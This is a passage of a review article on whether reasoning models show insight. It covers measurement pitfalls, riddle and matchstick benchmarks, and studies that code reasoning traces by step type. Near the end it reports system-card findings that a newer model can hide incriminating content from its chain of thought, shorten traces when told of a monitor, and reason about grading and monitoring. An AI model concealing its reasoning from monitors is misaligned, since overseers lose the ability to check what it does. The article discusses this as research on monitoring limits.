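A rising potential proves little by itself, because Bachmann and colleagues show mathematically that the average potential among traces that end correctly can never fall from one token to the next. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success, and its first step leads with equal probability to a position with a 10% chance or to a dead end. Every successful trace goes through the better position, so the average among successful traces rises from 5% to 10%, even if the model chose the step at random. Researchers therefore have to look at where the rise occurs. Bachmann and colleagues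 call a rise an "insight" when it comes with a hard conceptual step and a "jump" when the step looks trivial to a person. They attribute very late rises mostly to lucky guesses. Separating insights from jumps still depends on what people find difficult.

Researchers also have to run the test on each problem separately. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a 2025 analysis of repeated sampling, shows that the success curve for a whole benchmark depends on how single-attempt success rates vary between problems. Suppose half the problems have a 0.5 chance of being solved on each attempt and the other half have a 0.01 chance. The pooled success rate is 25.5% on the first attempt but only 2.6% on the sixth, because nearly all the problems still unsolved by then are hard ones. Researchers could easily mistake this drop for fixation, although the chance of solving each problem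 never changed.

Transfer to the next problem of the same kind helped researchers identify restructuring in people. A model's weights do not change between problems, so it can benefit only if the earlier trace stays in its context. It could then copy the move that solved the earlier problem instead of restructuring. A better test would use a second problem that needs the same representation but a different move, and compare the model's performance on it with its performance when the first problem is unrelated.

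A probe, a small classifier that reads information from the network's internal activity, could show whether the model has an answer before it writes one. A cruder method is to cut a trace short and ask for an answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) does this and reports that the probability of the correct answer often jumps suddenly. A "wait" before the jump tends to introduce a revision, while a "wait" after it re-checks a decision the model has already made. The word alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is still searching. The paper defines the jump as the point of greatest increase, which any rising curve has, so the evidence for suddenness is the size of the jump.

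Researchers can test whether the supposed turning point mattered by deleting it and everything after it, since later lines will usually repeat the new idea, and then letting the model continue. A drop in success would be evidence against the explanations that the model already had the answer or was only imitating insight. It would not distinguish restructuring from a lucky attempt, because deleting a lucky idea would also remove the solution.

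| Process | Resampling from successive points | Next problem of the same kind | Probe for the answer | Deleting the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Jumps at the turning point and stays high if the next try fails | Easier, even if the move differs | Correct answer appears around the turning point | Success falls to its earlier level |
| Repeated attempts | Flat between attempts, rises only during the successful one | No easier | A different answer with each attempt | Success falls to the usual rate |
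| Early answer | High from the start | Easier only if the model knows that answer too | Correct answer present during the "impasse" | No change |
| Imitation | No regular change at "stuck" or "wait" | Same phrases, no improvement | No regular link to the phrases | No change |

Real traces may well combine these processes. A model could make a dozen poor attempts, restructure the problem and then add a "wait" out of habit.

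### Gradual processes with sudden results

A gradual process inside the solver could also leave these stages in a trace. Sébastien Hélie and Ron Sun's explicit-implicit interaction theory, published in 2010, explains insight as the result of such a process. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) describes the theory's computer model as having separate but interacting modules for explicit and implicit knowledge. The model works on a problem in repeated rounds, and an insight occurs when its internal confidence crosses a threshold. If confidence rose by 5 points a round and the threshold were 70, the program would produce nothing for 13 rounds and answer on the 14th. This would leave the same record as the earlier example, without luck or a sudden change of representation.

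*Creative Sparks or Paralysis Traps?* lists the human results that the theory has accounted for, including the effects of a break on recalling words and a riddle in which a man wants a glass of water but no longer needs it after seeing a shotgun, because the fright cured his hiccups. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *New Psychology Theory Enables Computers To Mimic Human Creativity*, Sun suggested that the model could be a basis for creative AI programs. The model's success with the human tasks shows that a threshold is enough to produce insight-like behaviour, but people may produce it another way.

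Öllinger, Volz and Szathmáry (2018), in *Insight and Intuition*, report a proposal by Zander and colleagues that intuition builds continuously from experience, while insight is discontinuous. On that view, a model of slowly rising confidence describes intuition better than insight. But the eye-tracking studies found that people's attention can shift gradually before an answer that feels sudden. A probe reading that climbed steadily before a language model's turning point would therefore not rule out restructuring.

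A threshold in the measurement can also make a gradual process look sudden. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a network of about 20 million parameters to turn pictures of mazes into pictures with the solution drawn in red. It does this through a series of intermediate images. On 20 test mazes, the path was undetectable for the first 68% of the process. At 70%, 24.8% of the path's pixels had appeared, and at 72% nearly all of them had. Medeiros compares this to a eureka moment after unconscious work.

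The training method suggests a much simpler explanation. The network learned from straight-line blends of the unsolved and solved pictures, where each path pixel fades steadily from white to red. A pixel 70% of the way through has lost 70% of its green and blue. A detector that counted only pixels past about that point would find the whole path at once, and at the same moment in every maze, as happened here. Medeiros also saw faint pink along the entire path in the first 30% of the process. If anything, the network seems to find the path early and then draw it slowly, which is closer to an early answer than to insight.

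### Sudden change during training

Löwe and colleagues found sudden changes of strategy in a much simpler system, but over the course of learning. They had 99 people judge clouds of moving dots by pressing one of two keys, with feedback after each response. At first only the direction of movement predicted the right key. Later the colour of the dots, which was far easier to see, predicted it too, but participants weren't told. In 49 people, performance on the hardest trials improved more abruptly than in anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful.

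The researchers then trained 99 tiny networks on a version of the task. Each had two inputs, and its choice depended on the sign of this sum:

(motion gate × motion weight × motion input) + (colour gate × colour weight × colour input) + noise

Training adjusted the gates and weights slightly after every trial, and a constant penalty pulled the gates towards zero. Of the 99 networks, 46 switched abruptly to colour, after an average of 175 trials, compared with 130 for people.

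The abruptness comes from the multiplication. While the colour gate is near zero, the colour weight has almost no effect on the output, but random noise in training can still make it grow. The larger the weight, the harder each error pushes the gate open. With the researchers' settings, and ignoring noise, the push beats the penalty if

0.22 × colour weight × error > 0.07

Before colour became useful, the average colour weight was 1.2 in networks that later switched abruptly and 0.4 in the rest. The gate starts to open when the error exceeds about 0.27 for a weight of 1.2, or about 0.80 for a weight of 0.4. As the gate opens, the weight grows faster, which opens the gate further. Löwe and colleagues call the hidden weight "silent knowledge". When they gave a new set of networks the larger starting weights, the share that switched abruptly rose to 70.7%.

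This is good evidence that abrupt improvement does not need a special insight mechanism. But the result depends on the type of penalty. Networks with a different penalty or none did not reproduce the human pattern, in which delays varied and only some individuals switched. The people were also not stuck, since they already had a method that worked and did not know there was a better one.

The mechanism cannot operate within a reasoning trace either, because it changes the network's weights over hundreds of trials, and a reasoning model's weights normally stay fixed while it writes. Only the text and the internal activity computed from it change.

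Large models can also improve abruptly during training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a solution that works on new ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar plateau and jump when language models are trained with reinforcement learning to write programs, and presents this as evidence that the models discover new strategies.

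A plateau of this kind can arise simply because successes are rare. In DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing about correctness from a group of responses that are all wrong. If groups have sixteen responses and the success rate is 1 in 1,000, only 1.6% of groups contain a success. At a success rate of 5%, 56% do, so learning speeds up as the model improves. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained on problems of mixed length masters the short ones first, then gets almost no reward on the next length for a long time before improving rapidly.

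The test in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* combines the two kinds of change, because it concerns an "aha" within a trace but depends on a comparison with earlier checkpoints. A model that had been able to escape from an impasse since early in training would therefore not pass.

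## Test scores on insight problems

A test score counts only right answers, so it can't distinguish restructuring from repeated attempts, an early answer or imitation. It can still show which puzzles are hard for models, and a gap between scores on two puzzles that differ in a single detail can suggest why. Most of the scores below come from models released in 2025 or early 2026, and the best models have improved considerably since then.

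### Riddles that most models failed

Nazonazo are short Japanese riddles that depend on wordplay. A well-known one asks which *pan* (bread) nobody can eat. The answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. Others depend on reading numbers aloud as words, or on splitting a written character into its parts, much as a solver splits the X in a matchstick puzzle. Japanese people know these riddles from childhood, and most of the riddles require no special knowledge.

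In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 201 of these riddles. They also gave 126 people 20 riddles each from a set of 120. On that set, people averaged 52.9%, reasoning models 17.6% and other models 7.6%. Only OpenAI's GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored within the margin of error around the human average (46.6% to 59.2%). The researchers instructed every model to write only its answer. Reasoning models could still work on the riddle in their traces, while the others had to answer immediately, so part of the gap between the two groups probably reflects the chance to try more than one idea.

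The human average is less reliable than it looks, because scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20. If everyone had a 53% chance on each riddle, only about three people in a million would get all 20 right. An insight into one riddle would not by itself solve the other 19, though Mizumoto and colleagues regard the two peaks as consistent with earlier work on insight. The survey was online and the riddles came from a public website, so some people may have known the answers or looked them up, and others may have made little effort.

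Models sometimes wrote down the right answer and then gave a different one, which Mizumoto and colleagues call verification failure. They searched the traces of four models and counted how many wrong answers had an accepted answer, word for word, in the trace before the final line. This happened in 5% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% of those from Claude Opus 4, 31% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and 39% of those from Grok 4. Grok 4 got 72 of 194 riddles right and mentioned the right answer on 48 more. If it had given those answers, its score would have risen from 37% to 62%.

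The search misses answers in a different wording, so the researchers treat their figures as a minimum, but the figures could also be too high. A short word may appear in a trace for other reasons, and a model that runs through dozens of candidates will sometimes produce the right one without having worked out why it fits. A solver who has found the reading that makes a riddle work should easily recognise the answer, so when a model mentions the answer and moves on, repeated attempts explain this better than restructuring does.

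### Riddles with the trick removed

The low scores on nazonazo suggest that most models had not memorised the answers. Models may, however, answer famous English riddles correctly from memory, because the riddles and their solutions are widely available online and so are probably in the training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" for this overlap between test questions and training data.

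One way around the problem is to change a famous riddle so that the famous answer no longer fits. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 riddles. In one, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, and one of the fathers says that this is enough for one each. The solver has to notice that the same man can be both a father and a son, so the group can be just three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. A solver who makes the tempting assumption that there are four people will find no solution.

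In the altered version they catch four fish. The obvious reading is now correct, because there are four people and four fish. A solver who recalls the famous answer will still reply that they are a grandfather, a father and a son, which leaves one fish over.

Fascendini and colleagues gave both versions of each riddle to nine models, ten times each. They also gave 100 people at Princeton University three original and three altered riddles each. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that made logical sense.

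| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles. People's errors on the original riddles were less consistent, but 57.6% came from the opposite mistake of taking the riddle literally.

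To test whether models had memorized the original riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of the words in each one and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General ability could explain one of these results but not both, so together they are good evidence that memorization affects the answers. But memorization alone does not determine whether a model solves the altered version, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and usually detected when the trick was missing.

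Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the difference between models and people. Each person saw altered riddles alongside originals, and so could realise that some questions were straightforward. The models got each question in a separate session, and many questions end by asking how the situation is possible, which suggests there is something to explain. The models also ran without extended reasoning, so the results apply only to quick answers, not to long reasoning traces in which a model might notice its mistake.

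*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that 11 models were nearly perfect on 25 classic puzzles but did much worse on 149 altered versions, often because they repeated the solution to the original puzzle. Prompts that told the models to think in a structured way improved their scores but did not close the gap.

The size of such a gap depends heavily on how researchers choose the altered puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a classic puzzle about opening and closing 100 lockers and an edited version that needs none of the original reasoning. Google's Gemini gave the original's answer, 10, to both. But the puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still gave the old solution to an edited puzzle, and to try another edit if they did not. Failures on puzzles selected this way prove that the error exists, but the failure rate cannot show how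 common it is.

Altered riddles also test something different from insight, namely whether a solver notices that a familiar trick is missing. The original riddles test whether the solver can find the trick or remember it. A model could fail every altered riddle and still be good at restructuring problems it has never seen.

### Habits picked up from earlier problems

A habit can also form during an experiment. In the water-jug problems of Abraham and Edith Luchins, people who have solved several by a long method tend to keep using it on later ones that have a much shorter solution. Psychologists call this a mental set, a form of fixation.

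Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested whether GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models form a mental set. They used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. The long method is to add up the left side and subtract 7, and the shortcut is to cancel the sevens and add 5 and 9. In a second group of sums, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, nothing cancels. If the models do form a mental set, seeing the second group first should make them miss the shortcut.

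When models were prompted to work step by step, seeing the long sums first did not lower any model's accuracy on the shortcut sums. Correct solutions took three steps whether or not the model had seen the long sums first. Haq and colleagues still see signs of a mental set, because people need only one step for the shortcut sums. But the prompt required several steps, and the number of steps does not show which method the model used.

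The scores are also unreliable. There were only six sums of each kind, and three of the twelve answers in the printed key are wrong. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, for example, the key gives 15 when the answer is 19. Two of the errors are in the shortcut sums and one is in the long sums, so a model that answered everything correctly would score four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the long ones. GPT-4o got exactly these scores in every step-by-step condition, so it may have made no mistakes. If so, the sums were too easy for its accuracy to reveal a mental set.

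Li and Li's experiments on computer-checked proofs are much better evidence that recent text can keep a model stuck, because the model often copied its own failed attempt. But good examples can help. In a follow-up to the nazonazo study, Mizumoto and colleagues showed four models a few riddles with the reasoning written out. All four then did better, although the improvement was statistically significant for only two.

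### Quiz questions with a hidden connection

In one problem, the solver must name the two parts missing from a surviving present that Thomas Jefferson received in Paris. French craftsmen made the present from African materials, and someone may have removed the two parts to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. The answer is the two kings from a chess set. One model replied "chains and shackles", which fits Africa and Jefferson but doesn't explain what the craftsmen made or why exactly two parts are missing.

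The question comes from *What? Where? When?*, a long-running Russian quiz show in which teams of six have a minute to agree on an answer. *CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,061 of the show's questions into a test, in Russian and in English. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 76.0% in English at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 scored 21.0% with reasoning off and 53.5% at a medium setting. Comparing the two GPT-5.4 scores is more informative than comparing groups of models on nazonazo, because only the amount of reasoning changes. Reasoning clearly helps, but it could do so by allowing more attempts, better checking or a change of representation.

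Every model did worse on these questions than on a separate set that mainly needed factual knowledge. In English, the gap ranged from 6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for Mistral Large 3. Ismayilzada and colleagues matched the two sets for difficulty and concluded that models often know the relevant facts but fail to connect them. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-4o sorted the questions into factual and creative, and it agreed only moderately with two of the researchers on a sample they sorted themselves.

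Some of the errors look like the verification failures on nazonazo. One question asks for a property of cinema that puts the audience on D'Artagnan's side in *The Three Musketeers*, and adds that Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, was one too. The answer is a close-up, which in Russian is literally a "large plan". The model found the close-up and noticed the play on "plan", but then replaced the correct answer with "plan", an error that Ismayilzada and colleagues call overthinking.

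Contamination affects this test as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.7% in Russian, almost 10 points more than in English. The researchers took the 580 questions it had answered correctly only in Russian and asked it to pick the original wording of each among slightly altered copies. It succeeded about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This strongly suggests that many of these questions were in the model's training data. The result does not apply to the whole test, because the researchers chose the questions where memory was most likely to have helped.

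There is no proper human score to compare with these figures. Each question was answered correctly by at least one team, but that does not show how often a typical team succeeds.

### Matchsticks

Matchstick puzzles should allow a more direct comparison with people. In *MathSticks*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 400 false equations with digits made of matchsticks, as on a calculator display. The solver has to correct each equation by moving one or two sticks. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 38.5% from the picture alone and 60% when the prompt also gave the equation as text. Three people averaged 91.7%, taking about a minute per puzzle.

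The drop from 60% to 38.5% must come from trouble reading the picture, since the puzzles are the same. Seven of the models scored zero on everything, but that doesn't prove they had no idea of the solution. They had to name each move in a code such as "Move(A0, C3)", and some described their move in ordinary words, which the scoring program could not accept.

The human score is far higher than the 19.2% that Nasvytis and Fan found on puzzles that need a second equals sign. In *MathSticks* the solver cannot change the equals sign, so the move that makes III = III + III so difficult never comes up. The closest move is changing a plus to a minus, or the reverse. With the equation given as text, o3 solved 51% of the puzzles that involve a change of sign and 65% of the others. People also find it harder to change an operation than a number, so o3 may be making the same assumption. But Ji and colleagues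 give no separate human scores for the two kinds of puzzle, which may also differ in other ways, such as how many sticks have to move.

According to the paper's results table, o3 solved 72% of the puzzles with several solutions and 48% of those with only one, although the discussion describes the puzzles with several solutions as harder. Trial and error would produce the pattern in the table, because a solver who tries moves until one works is more likely to succeed when more moves work.

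### Scores in late 2026

None of these studies includes a model from the second half of 2026, so the nearest current scores come from other kinds of tests. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7%, and the leading model in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to a copy of the leaderboard published by Tabbit. A three-point lead over only nine people means little, but people no longer have the clear advantage they had in November 2025.

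Models have also caught up with people on puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A model that could only repeat familiar solutions would be unlikely to do this, although a fast, well-organised search might.

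The best models still lack consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on simple questions that come in groups of four closely related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a group. Models show a similar weakness on altered riddles, but the cause in this study is probably different, because 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models involved seeing what was in a picture.

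### Short solutions and exhaustive ones

Even a perfect score wouldn't show how a model finds its answers. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, using 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers chosen from those that users of the puzzle website Braingle had voted the hardest. They call a solution brute force if it works through the possibilities until one fits, and creative if it reframes the problem or finds a shortcut that avoids most of that work.

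One of the puzzles asks for a six-digit number. Its longest clue tells the solver to add up the number and five rearrangements of it, and then describes the first and last digits of the total. The clue looks like a recipe for tedious arithmetic. But between them, the six numbers put each digit in each of the six places exactly once, so the total is always the sum of the digits multiplied by 111,111. The digits of 416723 add up to 23, and

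23 × 111,111 = 2,555,553

The human solution starts from this fact, which quickly rules out most candidates. OpenAI's o3 left the clue until last, then wrote out all six numbers and added them up to check a candidate. Both methods give the same total, so a test that marks only the final answer would score them equally.

With a standard prompt, o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematical puzzles and 68.4% of the logical ones, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 66.8% and 44.6%. All seven models sometimes used brute force on puzzles where the human solution did not, but the stronger models did so less often. Models also used brute force more when they could not accurately summarise the human solution. This suggests that they often fall back on it because they cannot work out the shorter solution, and not simply because computation is easy for them.

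Hints also reduced brute force, but they improved accuracy less. They raised o3's score by 3.2 percentage points on the mathematical puzzles and 1.6 on the logical ones, and DeepSeek-R1's by about 5 on each. Two of the seven models did slightly worse on the mathematical puzzles with a hint. As with Weisberg and Alba's hint for the nine-dot problem, this suggests that lacking the crucial idea is not the only obstacle. But the hints may not always have contained that idea, and a model that already solves 80% of the puzzles has limited room to improve.

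Models were also poor at recognising a good solution. Han and colleagues took 14 puzzles that o3 had got wrong, told the models that the correct human solution was mistaken, and offered o3's flawed one as the correction. The models agreed more than 60% of the time. They may have been going along with the prompt, but the result fits the verification failures on nazonazo, where nobody had misled the models.

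The brute-force labels also have a weakness. The researchers asked o3 to judge whether each written solution, including its own, used brute force. OpenAI does not release o3's full traces, so the labels for o3's solutions describe only the explanations it presented. A model can try hundreds of candidates in its trace and then present the one that worked as a short, elegant argument.

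## Traces sorted into kinds of step, and how models differ

Researchers can learn more from a trace than whether its answer is right by splitting it into units, usually sentences, and labeling each one by its role in the solution. Psychologists call this coding and have long done it with recordings of people thinking aloud. Researchers can then count how much of a trace each kind of step takes up and see which kinds tend to follow which.

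The table below shows an invented trace for the matchstick problem III = III + III, coded with labels that researchers have applied to several models.

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| I have to fix III = III + III by moving one stick. | Read |
| The right side adds up to six, so the two sides are three apart. | Analyse |
| Next I'll move a stick from the last numeral to the first. | Plan |
| That gives IIII = III + II. | Implement |
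| Four isn't five, so this is wrong. | Verify |
| Hmm, I'm stuck. | Monitor |
| Maybe the plus sign can change too. | Explore |
| Laying its upright stick flat gives III = III = III. | Implement |
| All three numbers match and I moved one stick, so it works. | Verify |
| The answer is III = III = III. | Answer |

Two of the ten sentences are verification and one is exploration, or 20% and 10% of the trace. From the sixth sentence on, the order fits the four-stage model. But the labels cannot show whether the solver restructured the problem. The crucial idea about the plus sign gets the same label as any other guess, such as "Maybe I should take a stick from the middle numeral," and "I'm stuck" gets the same label as a passing "wait".

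Coding also takes judgement. "Four isn't five" could be a check or just the end of the calculation. Researchers therefore have two people label the same text separately and work out how far they agree, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80% of sentences and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa is 0.75. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

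### Labels from the study of human problem solving

Most of these labels come from the episode theory of Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics education researcher. He published it in 1985, after analysing hundreds of hours of tape of people thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar mathematics problems. The theory divides their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying; monitoring was added later. According to the theory, good solvers differ from others more in how they manage their knowledge than in what they know.

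*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to apply the theory to a reasoning model. Human annotators labelled 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's responses to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They also labelled whole paragraphs, because a paragraph can be a different kind of step from some of its sentences. In a paragraph that verifies an answer, for example, the model may plan the check, do a calculation and then judge the result, and only the sentence that judges the result is itself verification.

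The most common transitions between labels were from reading to analysing, from planning to implementing, and from exploring to analysing. Li, Zhang and colleagues see this as a strong match with human behaviour, but they did not label any human solutions for comparison. The match is also weak evidence of similarity, since a sentence announcing a calculation will normally come before the calculation, whether a person or a model writes it.

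Labelling by hand is slow, so the researchers tried several automatic methods. The best was GPT-4.1, which agreed with the human labels on 80.5% of a test set, with a kappa of 0.76, when its prompt included the coding guide and some examples. However, it applied the verification and exploration labels more often than people did. In the paper's table of errors, GPT-4.1 labelled 28% of the sentences as verification and 10% as exploration, compared with about 20% and 7% for people. This would make a model seem to check and explore more than it does, and these two labels matter most for the comparison with insight.

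### Fifteen models on the same problems

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, extended the method to 15 models and 100 competition-level problems. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences. On 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. The table gives the share of tokens that some of the models used for each of four kinds of step.

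| Model | Text that researchers could read | Implement | Analyse | Explore | Verify | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trace and answer | 36.4% | 30.8% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 9,250 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Trace and answer | 36.9% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12,931 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Answer | 65.8% | 13.0% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2,649 |
| GPT-4o | Answer | 40.8% | 22.7% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 690 |
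| o1-mini | Answer only, trace hidden | 42.0% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 563 |
| o3-mini | Answer only, trace hidden | 35.3% | 31.9% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 1,027 |

The two rows for Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, give the cleanest comparison because they show the same model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, it wrote almost three times as much calculation, about 15 times as much verification and nearly 60 times as much exploration. Exploration also best separates reasoning models from ordinary ones. It took up at least 9% of the text in all seven reasoning models with open traces, and less than 3% in all five ordinary models.

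Reasoning models differ more from each other on easy problems than on hard ones. On 50 grade-school word problems, Qwen3-32B spent 56% of its tokens on verification, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-R1. On the competition problems, both spent about 10%. Qwen3-32B therefore used a larger share of its tokens for checking on the problems where it was less likely to get stuck.

A model can learn some of these proportions by imitating a much stronger one. DeepSeek trained a series of small models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. The smallest, with roughly 1/450 of R1's parameters, spent 13% of its tokens on exploration and 11% on verification, much like R1. R1's own style may also come partly from imitation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* points out that R1's training included traces that DeepSeek had filtered and that people had sometimes corrected, so its human-like working is not purely a product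 of reinforcement learning.

Training a model to be brief can also change the proportions of the different kinds of step. One method cut the small model's responses from about 9,900 tokens to 2,400 and reduced verification from 11% to 7%, while the share of exploration rose slightly. Another cut them to 5,300 tokens and left verification at 10%. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a training method that shortens traces while barely changing the proportions.

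Models show similar differences on programming tasks. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, examined 1,150 traces from five open models. They derived 15 kinds of action from the traces instead of from a theory, such as spotting an ambiguity in the task or comparing two solutions. Two annotators agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.71. The Qwen3 models tended to revisit earlier steps, while a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from the requirements to the code. Halim and colleagues suspect that the models differ in this way because they were trained on different traces.

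In 500 traces from five of the open models, Li, Fan and colleagues found that a high share of exploration was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer. Answers were more often right when exploration led to monitoring or fresh analysis, and more often wrong when the model went straight from exploration to an answer. But hard problems probably cause both more exploration and more mistakes, and the analysis did not include difficulty as a predictor. It also cannot show whether the checking steps affect the answer, which would require experiments on the text.

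### What companies let people see

OpenAI hides the traces of o1-mini and o3-mini, so the researchers could code only their final answers. The table is therefore not a fair guide to how much these models explore, although it shows them exploring less than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. When Li, Fan and colleagues compared traces with final answers in models whose traces are open, they found that the traces typically switched between exploration and monitoring, while the answers mostly moved straight ahead.

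Many companies show users only a summary of the trace, which also hides most of the steps. A summary of the invented matchstick trace might read, "Turning the plus sign into an equals sign gives III = III = III, which is true." A coder would find one step of implementation and one check, but would miss the failed attempt, the impasse and the exploration. Two models could work in the same way and still look different because one company publishes the trace and the other a summary. Halim and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models for this reason. As a result, the detailed findings on traces come almost entirely from open models, most of them released in 2025 or earlier.

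For the newest closed models, the best evidence is what the companies publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra can produce a long internal chain of thought before it answers. It also says that Astra has more control over what it writes in this trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information, so the trace may reveal less. Forkast, a news site, reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

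OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. They don't show that Astra routinely conceals how it solves a puzzle. But simply telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, according to a passage of the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. If the model doesn't shorten every kind of step equally, the proportions of each kind in the trace will also change.

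A model may also do work that it never writes down. The system card measures how often Astra reasons about how OpenAI will grade or monitor it, and OpenAI revised that section to stress that the measure covers only what the model puts into words. Counts of verification have the same limit, because a network could compare two numbers without writing down the comparison. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which generally means running some of a network's layers several times before producing a token. If that is right, a trace from Astra could leave out more of the computation than a trace of the same length from DeepSeek-R1.

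### The same problems given to people

Human recordings are also incomplete, since people leave familiar steps unsaid. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison between human recordings and model traces. The revised version covers 192,212 traces from 18 models, although one of the 18 is actually a collection of curated traces about images. The direct comparison with people is much smaller, with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud on 30 problems and 450 traces from 15 models on the same problems.

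Ten of the problems are story problems with a definite answer, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are open-ended cases. In one, a close friend is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer texts, and the solver has to work out what is happening and what to do. GPT-4.1 scored every trace on 28 elements of reasoning, giving 0 if an element was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The researchers then adjusted the scores for length. Four of the elements are the most directly relevant to insight and checking.

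| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Restructuring | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

People and models differ most clearly in how coherent their reasoning is when they get a problem wrong. People usually sound confused, whereas a model's reasoning tends to be almost as coherent as when it gets the problem right. People also comment on their own abilities more than models do, for example by saying they aren't good at this type of problem, and they do so slightly more when they fail. This fits the five-square experiment, where people who failed were much more likely to press the "I'm stuck" button.

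Restructuring scored higher in models than in people, but this is poor evidence that models have more insights. After the adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements scored higher in models, probably in part because models spell out more of what they do. If Durkin was right that people fall silent just before they see a problem differently, recordings of people will miss restructuring in particular. GPT-4.1 could also have counted text that only imitates reframing as restructuring.

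Backtracking was almost unrelated to success in people, while models backtracked more in successful traces. In the larger set of traces, however, backtracking was associated with failure on problems that call for a standard procedure.

The marking may have favoured the models. For problems without a definite answer, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a sensible human answer that took a different approach could have been marked wrong. Judging from the averages, about 38% of the human attempts and 80% of the model attempts counted as right. If so, the last column of the table is based on only about 90 traces.

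Models also checked their work much less on the open-ended problems than on the other two kinds, while people checked about as often on all three. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learn to check from training on problems with verifiable answers, and so do it less when they cannot recompute the answer. This is plausible, and it would mean that how much models check depends more on the type of problem than on any sign of trouble. But the 30 problems were not insight problems, so the comparison shows how people and models reason in general, not what they do at an impasse.

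### A sequence or a loop

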